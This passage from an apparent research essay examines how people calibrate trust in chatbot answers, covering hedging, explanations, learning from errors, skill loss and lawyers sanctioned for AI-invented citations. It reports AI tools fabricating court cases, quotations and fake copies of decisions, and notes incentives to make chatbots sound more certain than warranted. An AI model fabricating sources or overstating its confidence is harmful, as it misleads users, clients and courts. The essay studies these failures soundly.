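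Sources can also affect people who don't read them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links. Rejecting answers without sources works only if right answers have sources more often than wrong ones, and in this experiment both had them equally often. It would also fail with a chatbot that invents references.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of these contradicted answers, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradicted answers concerned only three questions, so something else about those questions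 may explain part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so any contradiction in this set of answers indicated an error.

### Explanations that people can test

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people test whether the answer is right. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a route is much faster than finding one, so people can accept good answers quickly and save their effort for the mazes the AI gets wrong.

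Checking a drawn route can show that a maze has a route out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none, because the AI may have missed one. A small change to the question can also make the same kind of explanation useless. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a route to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

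Their argument explains why research on AI explanations has had such disappointing results. Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people and the AI together did better than either did alone:

| Type of explanation | Comparisons | Did people and the AI do better together than either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Let people test the answer | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| Did not let people test it | 21 | No |
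| Did not let people test it | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and multiple-choice questions. Most of the failures involved predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend, how much someone earned or whether a review was fake. The explanations for these predictions typically showed which features had influenced the AI. A judge who knows that a defendant's age counted heavily still can't tell whether this defendant will reoffend, and nothing in the case file can settle the question.

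The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies' results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people check the AI's answer, so the results could have influenced their decisions. The tasks also differed in many other ways that could have produced the pattern.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people test the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a few words of praise, the reader may be misled, because the rest of the review may say the film was terrible.

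A person can see the maze's walls, but the facts in a chatbot's explanation may be false. Readers could use the population figures to test whether the answer about Brazil followed from them, but they would need a source to check the figures themselves. In the warfarin case, the woman couldn't test an explanation such as "a few days is too short to cause bleeding." A quotation from the leaflet, with the name of its section, would let her check the claim in a minute and make her more likely to find an error.

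### Warnings and forced effort

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed. In one study they cite, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Because the warning is the same for every answer, it can't help anyone choose what to check.

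Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail let people check its answers selectively. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light for physicians gave more specific guidance by rating each recommendation separately.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think harder about every answer. In the study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, others waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an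 explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can compare it with their own. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement could help people choose which answers to check. A 30-second delay doesn't help with that choice because it is the same for every answer. But the comparison helps only people who can produce a reasonable answer of their own, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that they and the AI both make.

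In the 400-person trial described earlier, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*) tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer. Each person answered two law school admission test questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then after seeing good or bad advice from GPT-4o.

| Change to the advice | Logic questions | Jar estimates |
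|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Improved appropriate reliance | No clear improvement |
| Highlighting | Less overreliance, no clear improvement in appropriate reliance | Fewer people fully adopted good advice |
| Implied answer | Less overreliance, no clear improvement in appropriate reliance | Less overreliance, but also less use of good advice |

The disclaimer's success is surprising because general warnings have worked poorly elsewhere. It was more specific than most, telling people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. It reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so it did more than make people cautious. But it worked on only one of two tasks, with two questions, and was the only clear success in six comparisons.

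Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people took good advice by the rate at which they took bad advice. This ratio can rise when people become more cautious, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. For example, someone who takes 60 percent of good advice and 30 percent of bad has a ratio of 2. With more caution alone, they might take 45 percent of good advice and 18 percent of bad, which raises the ratio to 2.5. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret the ratio.

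None of the changes brought people close to making the best use of the advice. On the logic questions, participants answered 36.0 percent correctly at first and 46.1 percent after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored 62.1 percent. They also tended to gain more confidence after relying on the wrong answer than after relying on the right one, so their confidence was a poor guide to which decisions to check again.

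### How a chatbot should express doubt

These studies suggest that a chatbot should hedge only on the answers most likely to be wrong. The usual objection to hedging is that people learn to ignore it. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own disclaimer and compare it to alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing warnings that are usually unfounded.

A simple example shows why ignoring constant hedges can be sensible. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

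| What the chatbot hedges | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 10% | None are unhedged |
| 20 answers at random | 10% | 10% |
| 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones | 40% | 2.5% |

If a check costs 10 and finds 80 percent of errors, and an error costs 100, checking is worthwhile only when an answer has more than a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong. A user who knows how the chatbot behaves should therefore ignore the hedges in the first two rows and act on those in the third. If the chatbot hedges everything, users who ignore the hedges are not careless, because the hedges don't help them choose which answers to check.

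Selective hedging may lead people to treat unhedged answers as safe. One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". In the example, 2.5 percent of the unhedged answers are still wrong. If the harm from an error is 1,000, as it might be with warfarin, checking is worthwhile above a 1.25 percent chance of error, so the user should check the unhedged answers too. Kim and colleagues' figures don't show this danger, since people who saw some hedges rejected unhedged wrong answers at least as often as people who saw none. But participants answered only eight questions, too few to show what people learn from months of use.

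Selective hedging also requires some sign to the model that it might be wrong. When there is none, the model could still tell users what its answer depends on. For example, a chatbot could say that ibuprofen can be dangerous with blood thinners and ask whether the person takes any.

The best hedge would probably identify the doubtful claim and say how to check it. For the question about ibuprofen, the chatbot might say it is unsure whether even a few days is safe with warfarin, and that the leaflet's section on interactions or a pharmacist could settle it. A specific reason for doubt and an easy way to test the answer are the features that have shown the most promise separately, but none of these experiments tested them together, so the benefit of combining them is still a guess.

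Companies may be reluctant to make their chatbots hedge more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. In Fregosi and colleagues' study, participants rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). A company that judges its chatbot by how much people like it has a reason to make it sound more certain than it should.

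## How trust and checking change with experience

A new user of a chatbot doesn't know how often it is wrong, and she has to learn this before her trust can be calibrated. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, call calibrated trust "fundamentally a learning problem" and propose teaching it in schools, along with how AI systems work. Adults who already use chatbots have to learn mostly from experience, which can mislead them.

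### The feedback problem

A wrong answer can look just like a right one until someone checks it or is harmed by acting on it. A user who stops checking therefore stops finding errors, and loses the evidence that would persuade her to start checking again.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of answers wrong, a check finds 80 percent of errors, and checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of answers are wrong. A user asks 100 questions a month and counts every answer as right unless she has found an error in it.

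| Month | Answers checked | Wrong answers | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8% |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 4 | 4% |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the second month she is busy and checks only 50 of the 100 answers. She finds four errors, so the error rate among the answers she checked is still 8 percent. But she counts the unchecked answers as right, which makes the rate look like 4 percent, and she decides that checking isn't worth the trouble. In the third month she checks nothing, and the chatbot seems perfect.

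Too much checking is easier to correct than too little, because someone who looks up every answer learns how reliable the chatbot is and can discover that it's safe to check less. Someone who refuses to use chatbots learns as little about their reliability as someone who never checks.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

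| | AI with a record of right advice persuaded people | AI with a record of wrong advice persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each discussion | 67% of the time | 21% |
| People did not learn the right answer | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that was always wrong was at least as persuasive as one that was always right. With feedback, people could tell the two apart after a few conversations. They mostly relied heavily on the AI at first and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors.

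The experiment made it hard to learn in any other way. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and chose questions so difficult that people in a pretest got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. Jones and colleagues note that in some earlier research on human advisors, people learned without feedback whom to rely on, for instance when an advisor was much less accurate than they were. So a pharmacist may notice that a chatbot is unreliable on drug interactions just by reading its answers, while a patient has to look the interactions up.

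Trust can also rise during a single conversation. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with an AI's help. With each turn, their trust in the AI rose by about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. The rise in trust came mainly from people who started with little trust, so some of them may have discovered that the AI was useful. But people who trust the AI more and themselves less after every exchange have less and less reason to question it, regardless of how good its answers are.

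### How people respond to hallucinations

People get feedback when they catch a chatbot inventing something. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about such experiences. Their online survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and consisted mainly of open questions. Of the respondents who used AI, 68 percent said they had noticed hallucinations.

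Hallucinations had not changed the trust of 49 percent of respondents, while 20 percent reported a slight fall in trust and 31 percent a large one. Some went back to Google for information, and others kept using the chatbot but with more caution. Thirty-eight percent said they always checked AI answers, 51 percent said they checked some, and 11 percent said they never did. Respondents said they checked more for university or professional work than for everyday questions.

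Ryser and colleagues conclude that people recalibrated their trust rather than losing it in general. That is a generous reading, because half the participants reported losing some trust and almost a third reported losing a lot. A few of these participants seem to have lost it during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example of a hallucination.

More seriously, the survey didn't measure how accurate the AI's answers were, so it can't show whether anyone's trust matched the AI's reliability. The 49 percent whose trust didn't change could include people who had always expected errors and people who ignored clear evidence of them.

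Participants could also learn only from the errors they caught. Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognized them by their poor content. A well-written false answer might have gone unnoticed and left their trust unchanged. Fourteen percent of users weren't sure whether they had ever received a hallucination.

The reports of checking may also be unreliable, because some people who said they checked everything admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite other surveys that found much lower rates of checking. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In one by the consulting firm EY, only 27 percent of respondents in Germany reported checking AI content regularly.

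One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but this person's trust fell to 70 or 80 percent when the answer had to be right. This shows how easily caution can be mistaken for calibrated trust. A chatbot's accuracy doesn't depend on whether someone needs the answer for an essay. Higher stakes are a reason to check the answer, even if trust stays the same.

The survey is better evidence that people believe they check selectively. Another participant said they were more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when the answer seemed illogical, or when they knew too little to judge it. This is close to what the cost rule recommends, but nobody observed whether the participant actually checked this way.

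### Trust after a single error

Some people lose trust in an AI after it makes an error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize, 17.5 percent of people's reactions to a hallucination expressed a loss of trust. Acceptance that AI makes mistakes was slightly more common (20.1 percent), as was making future trust depend on better performance (also 20.1 percent), and 15.5 percent of reactions mentioned using the AI differently in future.

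*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid to use an AI tool. The average bid fell gradually with the number of errors they had seen, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not clearly put people off more than errors on hard ones. Everyone in this comparison had seen at least one error, so it can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

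In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

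Losing trust in an aid quickly after an error and regaining it slowly may be reasonable, even if it can look like an overreaction. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure that an aid is good, meaning that it is wrong 1 percent of the time, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is poor and wrong 20 percent of the time. A poor aid is 20 times as likely to make an error, so after seeing one she should be only 31 percent sure that the aid is good. A right answer is much weaker evidence, because good and poor aids are both usually right. She would need to see about 14 right answers in a row to be 90 percent sure again.

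An early failure affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Those who had seen one looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for those who hadn't, and they kept this up as their trust recovered. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't.

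### Training people with planted failures

If experiencing failures makes people check, trainers can expose them to failures on purpose. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people in a similar simulation. Some participants practiced with an aid that occasionally gave false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had experienced the failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterward.

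Even people who had practiced with failures did not check everything, and Manzey and colleagues report that about 21 percent of all participants followed a false diagnosis in the test. An earlier report by the same three researchers found that practice with false diagnoses did not make people watch the system more closely when the aid showed no alarm. They had learned to question the aid's diagnoses, but not to look for faults it had missed.

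In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 23 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. About half of the students also practiced with an aid that missed two of ten faults.

| What happened in the test | Practiced with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
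| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |

By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others, because they had learned from the first what they had not learned from the warning. But the students who had practiced with missed faults had learned to look only for missed faults, so their practice did little to help when the aid later gave a false diagnosis. Overall, 74 percent of the students followed that diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

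Bahner and colleagues point out that this is partly a good sign, since people should trust each function of a system according to its own record. Every diagnosis the students had seen until then was right. But trust calibrated by experience can leave people unprepared for a kind of failure they haven't met, so the researchers recommend including every kind in training, which would be a long list for chatbots. Someone who has caught an invented reference may start checking that references exist, but not that they support the answer.

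These results also help explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not cure complacency in novices or experts. Practice with a system that works teaches people that it works, but practice helped in these experiments when it included failures and people found out about them. The 2010 review also concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The later experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that experience of failure can make it much less common, at least for a few hours and for the kind of error people have seen before.

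### When checking becomes a routine

Manzey and colleagues found little sign that people check less after a long run of right answers, though they should if they check because they expect errors. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed a false diagnosis after five right ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 right ones. But the experiment lasted hours, and habits at work form over months or years.

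Checking less can also be sensible. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students learned to check more efficiently. They gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential for confirming a diagnosis, while still checking more than 90 percent of the essential ones.

People can also keep checking without paying attention, and a computer log can record such a check as complete. In that earlier experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's first false diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to expose it. In the later experiment, five of the 11 students who were fooled had done the same, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen.

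Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, raise the same problem on a much larger scale. By default, the agent used to ask permission before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, and suggests that many were clicking without reading. They may have been, but careful users would also have approved 97 percent if that share of the commands were safe. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers would have to plant some unsafe commands and see who refused them. Anthropic gave the figure while explaining why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic system.

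The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to an Anthropic text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for when they need to intervene.

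That would be a move from checking everything to checking selectively, which we would hope to see as people learn. But an interruption doesn't show that the user had found an error, since she might just have wanted to add something. The Decoder also mentions that experienced users set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving, so trust isn't the only thing that changed. And people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones among the experienced users.

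### Losing the skill to check

People who let an AI do a task may get worse at it, and then worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab to see whether a chatbot would teach them to recognize fake news. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged it again. Then they judged new items without the chatbot.

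The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. When they judged new items alone straight afterward, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same. They seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, because merely becoming readier to believe everything should have improved their accuracy on real news.

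It is less clear that participants lost a lasting skill. The 15-point fall is measured from a test taken right after their first session with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from before the study started. The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. On those tests, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could have been chance. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that part of the larger fall may reflect fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and such a group might have declined too.

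Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the month went on, but this isn't clear evidence of overreliance. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people had good reason to agree with it.

About a quarter of the participants came to feel that the chatbot had taught them to spot false news, although the group as a whole showed no improvement. The researchers classed another fifth as "Dependency Developers", who gradually let the AI do the work. These categories are shaky, because the paper uses the same participant, with the same quotations, as an example of both a dependency developer and a growing skeptic.

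Other evidence suggests that people lose mainly the skills they stop using. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it. In the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one aid took over stabilizing the system after a fault, and students who used it did not improve at stabilizing the system by hand as the others did. But they improved as much at diagnosing faults as students who had worked without any aid. They had kept comparing the aid's diagnoses with the readings, which probably gave them the practice they needed.

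Checking becomes less valuable as people lose skill, because they catch fewer errors. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong, an error costs $400 and a check costs $10. A person who catches 80 percent of errors saves $16 per check on average, so checking is worthwhile. If her skill declines until she catches only 40 percent, she saves $8, which is less than the check costs, and she is better off not checking. But if she stops, she loses her remaining practice, and her skill may decline further. She may not notice the decline, because she doesn't see the errors she misses.

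Some checks require more skill than others. A pharmacist who judges an answer by whether it sounds right relies entirely on what she remembers. If she looks the drugs up in a reference book, she needs only enough knowledge to find and understand the entry. People who rely on AI for most of their work could therefore protect themselves by checking answers against outside sources more often and relying less on their own impressions.

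In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to spot more fakes on their own afterward, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. This fits the idea that effort preserves skill, but the evidence is weak because the researchers looked at many features of the conversations, and some would be linked to accuracy by chance.

### As errors become rarer

As chatbots improve, checking their answers becomes less worthwhile on average, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice because developers and users are likely to find the obvious ones first. Suppose an older chatbot makes eight obvious errors and two subtle ones in 100 answers, and a newer one makes only the two subtle ones. A user who skims each answer for errors catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones.

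| In 100 answers | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 |
| Errors found by quick reading | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Errors left after quick reading | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Errors left without any checking | 10 | 2 |

The newer chatbot makes a fifth as many errors as the older one, but users who read its answers quickly find only a nineteenth as many. A user who switches to the newer chatbot and stops checking still ends up with fewer errors than when she checked every answer from the older one, so for everyday questions she is right to stop checking.

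For a question about warfarin, she should change how she checks, because a better chatbot can make a quick check pointless while a thorough one remains worthwhile. If an error counts as a loss of 1,000, quick reading prevents an average loss of 76 per answer with the older chatbot but only 4 with the newer one. With the newer one, looking in the leaflet still prevents an average loss of 16 if it finds 80 percent of subtle errors.

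The feedback problem also gets worse with the newer chatbot. A user who gives every answer a quick read finds an error about once in 13 answers with the older chatbot and once in 250 with the newer one. If she asks the newer one five medical questions a month, she will wait about four years, on average, to find an error.

A hospital could shorten that wait by putting deliberate errors in staff training exercises and showing staff which ones they missed. A patient at home would learn more from a published test of the chatbot on questions like hers than from years of answers that seemed fine.

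## Lawyers, courts and the duty to check

A lawyer who files a document in court has a professional duty to check the law in it, wherever it came from, whereas a patient can choose whether to check a chatbot's answer. The basic check is also simple, because it only involves confirming that the cited case exists and supports the point. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite invented cases.

### How an invented citation reaches a court

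Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A chatbot can produce a convincing case name, court and reference number for a decision that does not exist.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin describes the case in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. It gave them at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations, which they included in their brief. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

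The errors were harder to see in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit case in which a court-appointed lawyer was appealing a client's sentence for drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research company Westlaw, and the tool drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". All the problem citations referred to real authorities, but three quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, but the court had upheld that sentence. The judges ordered the lawyer to send them every authority he had cited and explain how he had checked the brief. He admitted that he had not adequately reviewed the AI's draft.

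Six hours of editing did not expose errors that reading a few cited pages would have revealed. An editor can improve the text around a quotation without checking the quotation against its source, much as a chatbot user can reread a fluent answer without consulting a source.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to the check that catches it:

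| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

People who confirm that a case exists can wrongly believe they have also checked what it says. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers who had confirmed that their cases were real and relevant but had not compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. Even when a lawyer finds a false quotation, the legal error may remain. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

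### What a count of failures can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The database covers court decisions from dozens of countries but is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A case generally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI made up, although Charlotin includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

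The database includes only the failures that a judge noticed and wrote about. It leaves out lawyers who found an invented case and deleted it, and lawyers whose invented cases nobody noticed. It therefore doesn't show how often lawyers check, or how often their checks succeed.

Suppose lawyers write 100,000 briefs with AI, and anyone who checks a brief finds every invented case in it. Very different habits can lead to similar counts:

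| Drafts with an invented case | Drafts that lawyers check | Briefs filed with an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 800 |

If lawyers moved from the second row to the third, the count would fall by a fifth even though they were checking far less.

This matters because the real count seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That explanation is plausible, and it could hold even if lawyers have become no more careful. By late November he had logged only 117 cases in the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. The drop is probably that steep partly because he hasn't found some cases yet.

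Some errors may also have become harder for judges to notice. Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026) that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

A smaller British collection has the same limits. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors. To compare the groups, we would need to know how many filings each prepared with AI.

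### What courts punish

Courts fault lawyers for failing to check AI output, but generally accept the use of AI. Judge Elrod wrote that AI can help lawyers if they use it "properly and carefully". In that case, the court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

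Bush (2026), writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, took the same approach. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs in a dispute over a fireworks show. They held that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges did not expressly find that AI had produced the fakes. They didn't need to, because the lawyers would have been at fault either way.

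| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Mata* (June 2023) | $5,000 fine, letters to the client and judges |
| *Fletcher* (February 2026) | $2,500 fine |
| *Whiting* (March 2026) | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs |
| *Farris* (April 2026) | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |

The lawyer in *Farris* had cooperated and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. His client also suffered, because a new lawyer had to start the appeal again.

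Lawyers can't pass the duty to someone else. The *Farris* judges criticized the lawyer for relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal held a lawyer responsible for invented citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted (Wilbur, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, 2026). A Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers for signing filings that contained fabricated law (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit*, 2026).

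The American Bar Association has applied the same reasoning in telling its members that their existing duties of competence and honesty toward the court apply to AI-written text, so they must verify citations and factual claims before filing. The *Farris* judges added other steps that may be relevant, such as considering whether to tell clients about AI use, protecting confidential information and setting a firm-wide policy.

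Courts disagree about whether to add a rule specific to AI. The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Fletcher*, proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. It dropped the proposal after a public comment period in which many people argued that existing rules already required accuracy. But one state recently changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

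### Whether penalties make checking worthwhile

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because the penalties for skipping a check outweigh the effort of making it. This reasoning suggests that penalties sustain some checks better than others.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, 2 percent of AI drafts contain an invented case, and someone notices half of those that reach a court. Skipping the check then gives her a 1 percent chance of getting caught. Looking up every citation takes ten minutes, or $50 of her time, so it is worthwhile if getting caught would cost her more than $5,000. Now suppose that another 2 percent of drafts misdescribe a real case, that someone notices half of these too, and that reading all the cases takes two hours, or $600 of her time. Reading them is worthwhile only if getting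 caught would cost her more than $60,000.

Most of the fines above are too small on their own to justify the reading. A suspension or a damaged reputation could easily cost a lawyer more than $60,000, but a lawyer who has never faced either may give them little weight. The client's possible loss is another reason to check, but the lawyer doesn't bear all of it, just as a hospital employee doesn't bear all the harm from an error. These incentives could help explain why some lawyers confirm that a case exists without reading it.

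### Whether checking cancels the time AI saves

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) questions whether AI saves lawyers much time once they check its work properly. The net value of AI is the efficiency it brings minus the burden of verification. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), Yuvaraj hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so AI will often have negligible value for research, drafting and document review. Yuvaraj reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

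*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that lawyers already have to check everything, including memos from junior colleagues. It argues that a rough first draft still saves time, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. The critique has no such data either, so the dispute is mostly about what to count.

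An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a brief takes ten hours by hand, four of them spent reading cases.

| | By hand | With a good AI draft | With a poor AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cases | 4 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Other research and writing | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Correcting the draft | None | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |

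A careful lawyer would spend the four hours reading the cases even without AI. A good draft saves her three hours, but a poor one adds an hour because she also has to read cases that turn out to be useless and then replace them. Even with a perfect draft, the work would take five hours, since she would still have to read the cases. Compulsory checking therefore limits how much time AI can save, but it doesn't follow that checking time rises to match every gain.

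Another claim in the critique is that many litigators don't read the cases they cite, but copy citations from old documents or rely on summaries. If this is true, proper checking would be new work for them, which supports Yuvaraj's argument. A lawyer with more than three decades of practice replied in the comments that they had never seen this happen.

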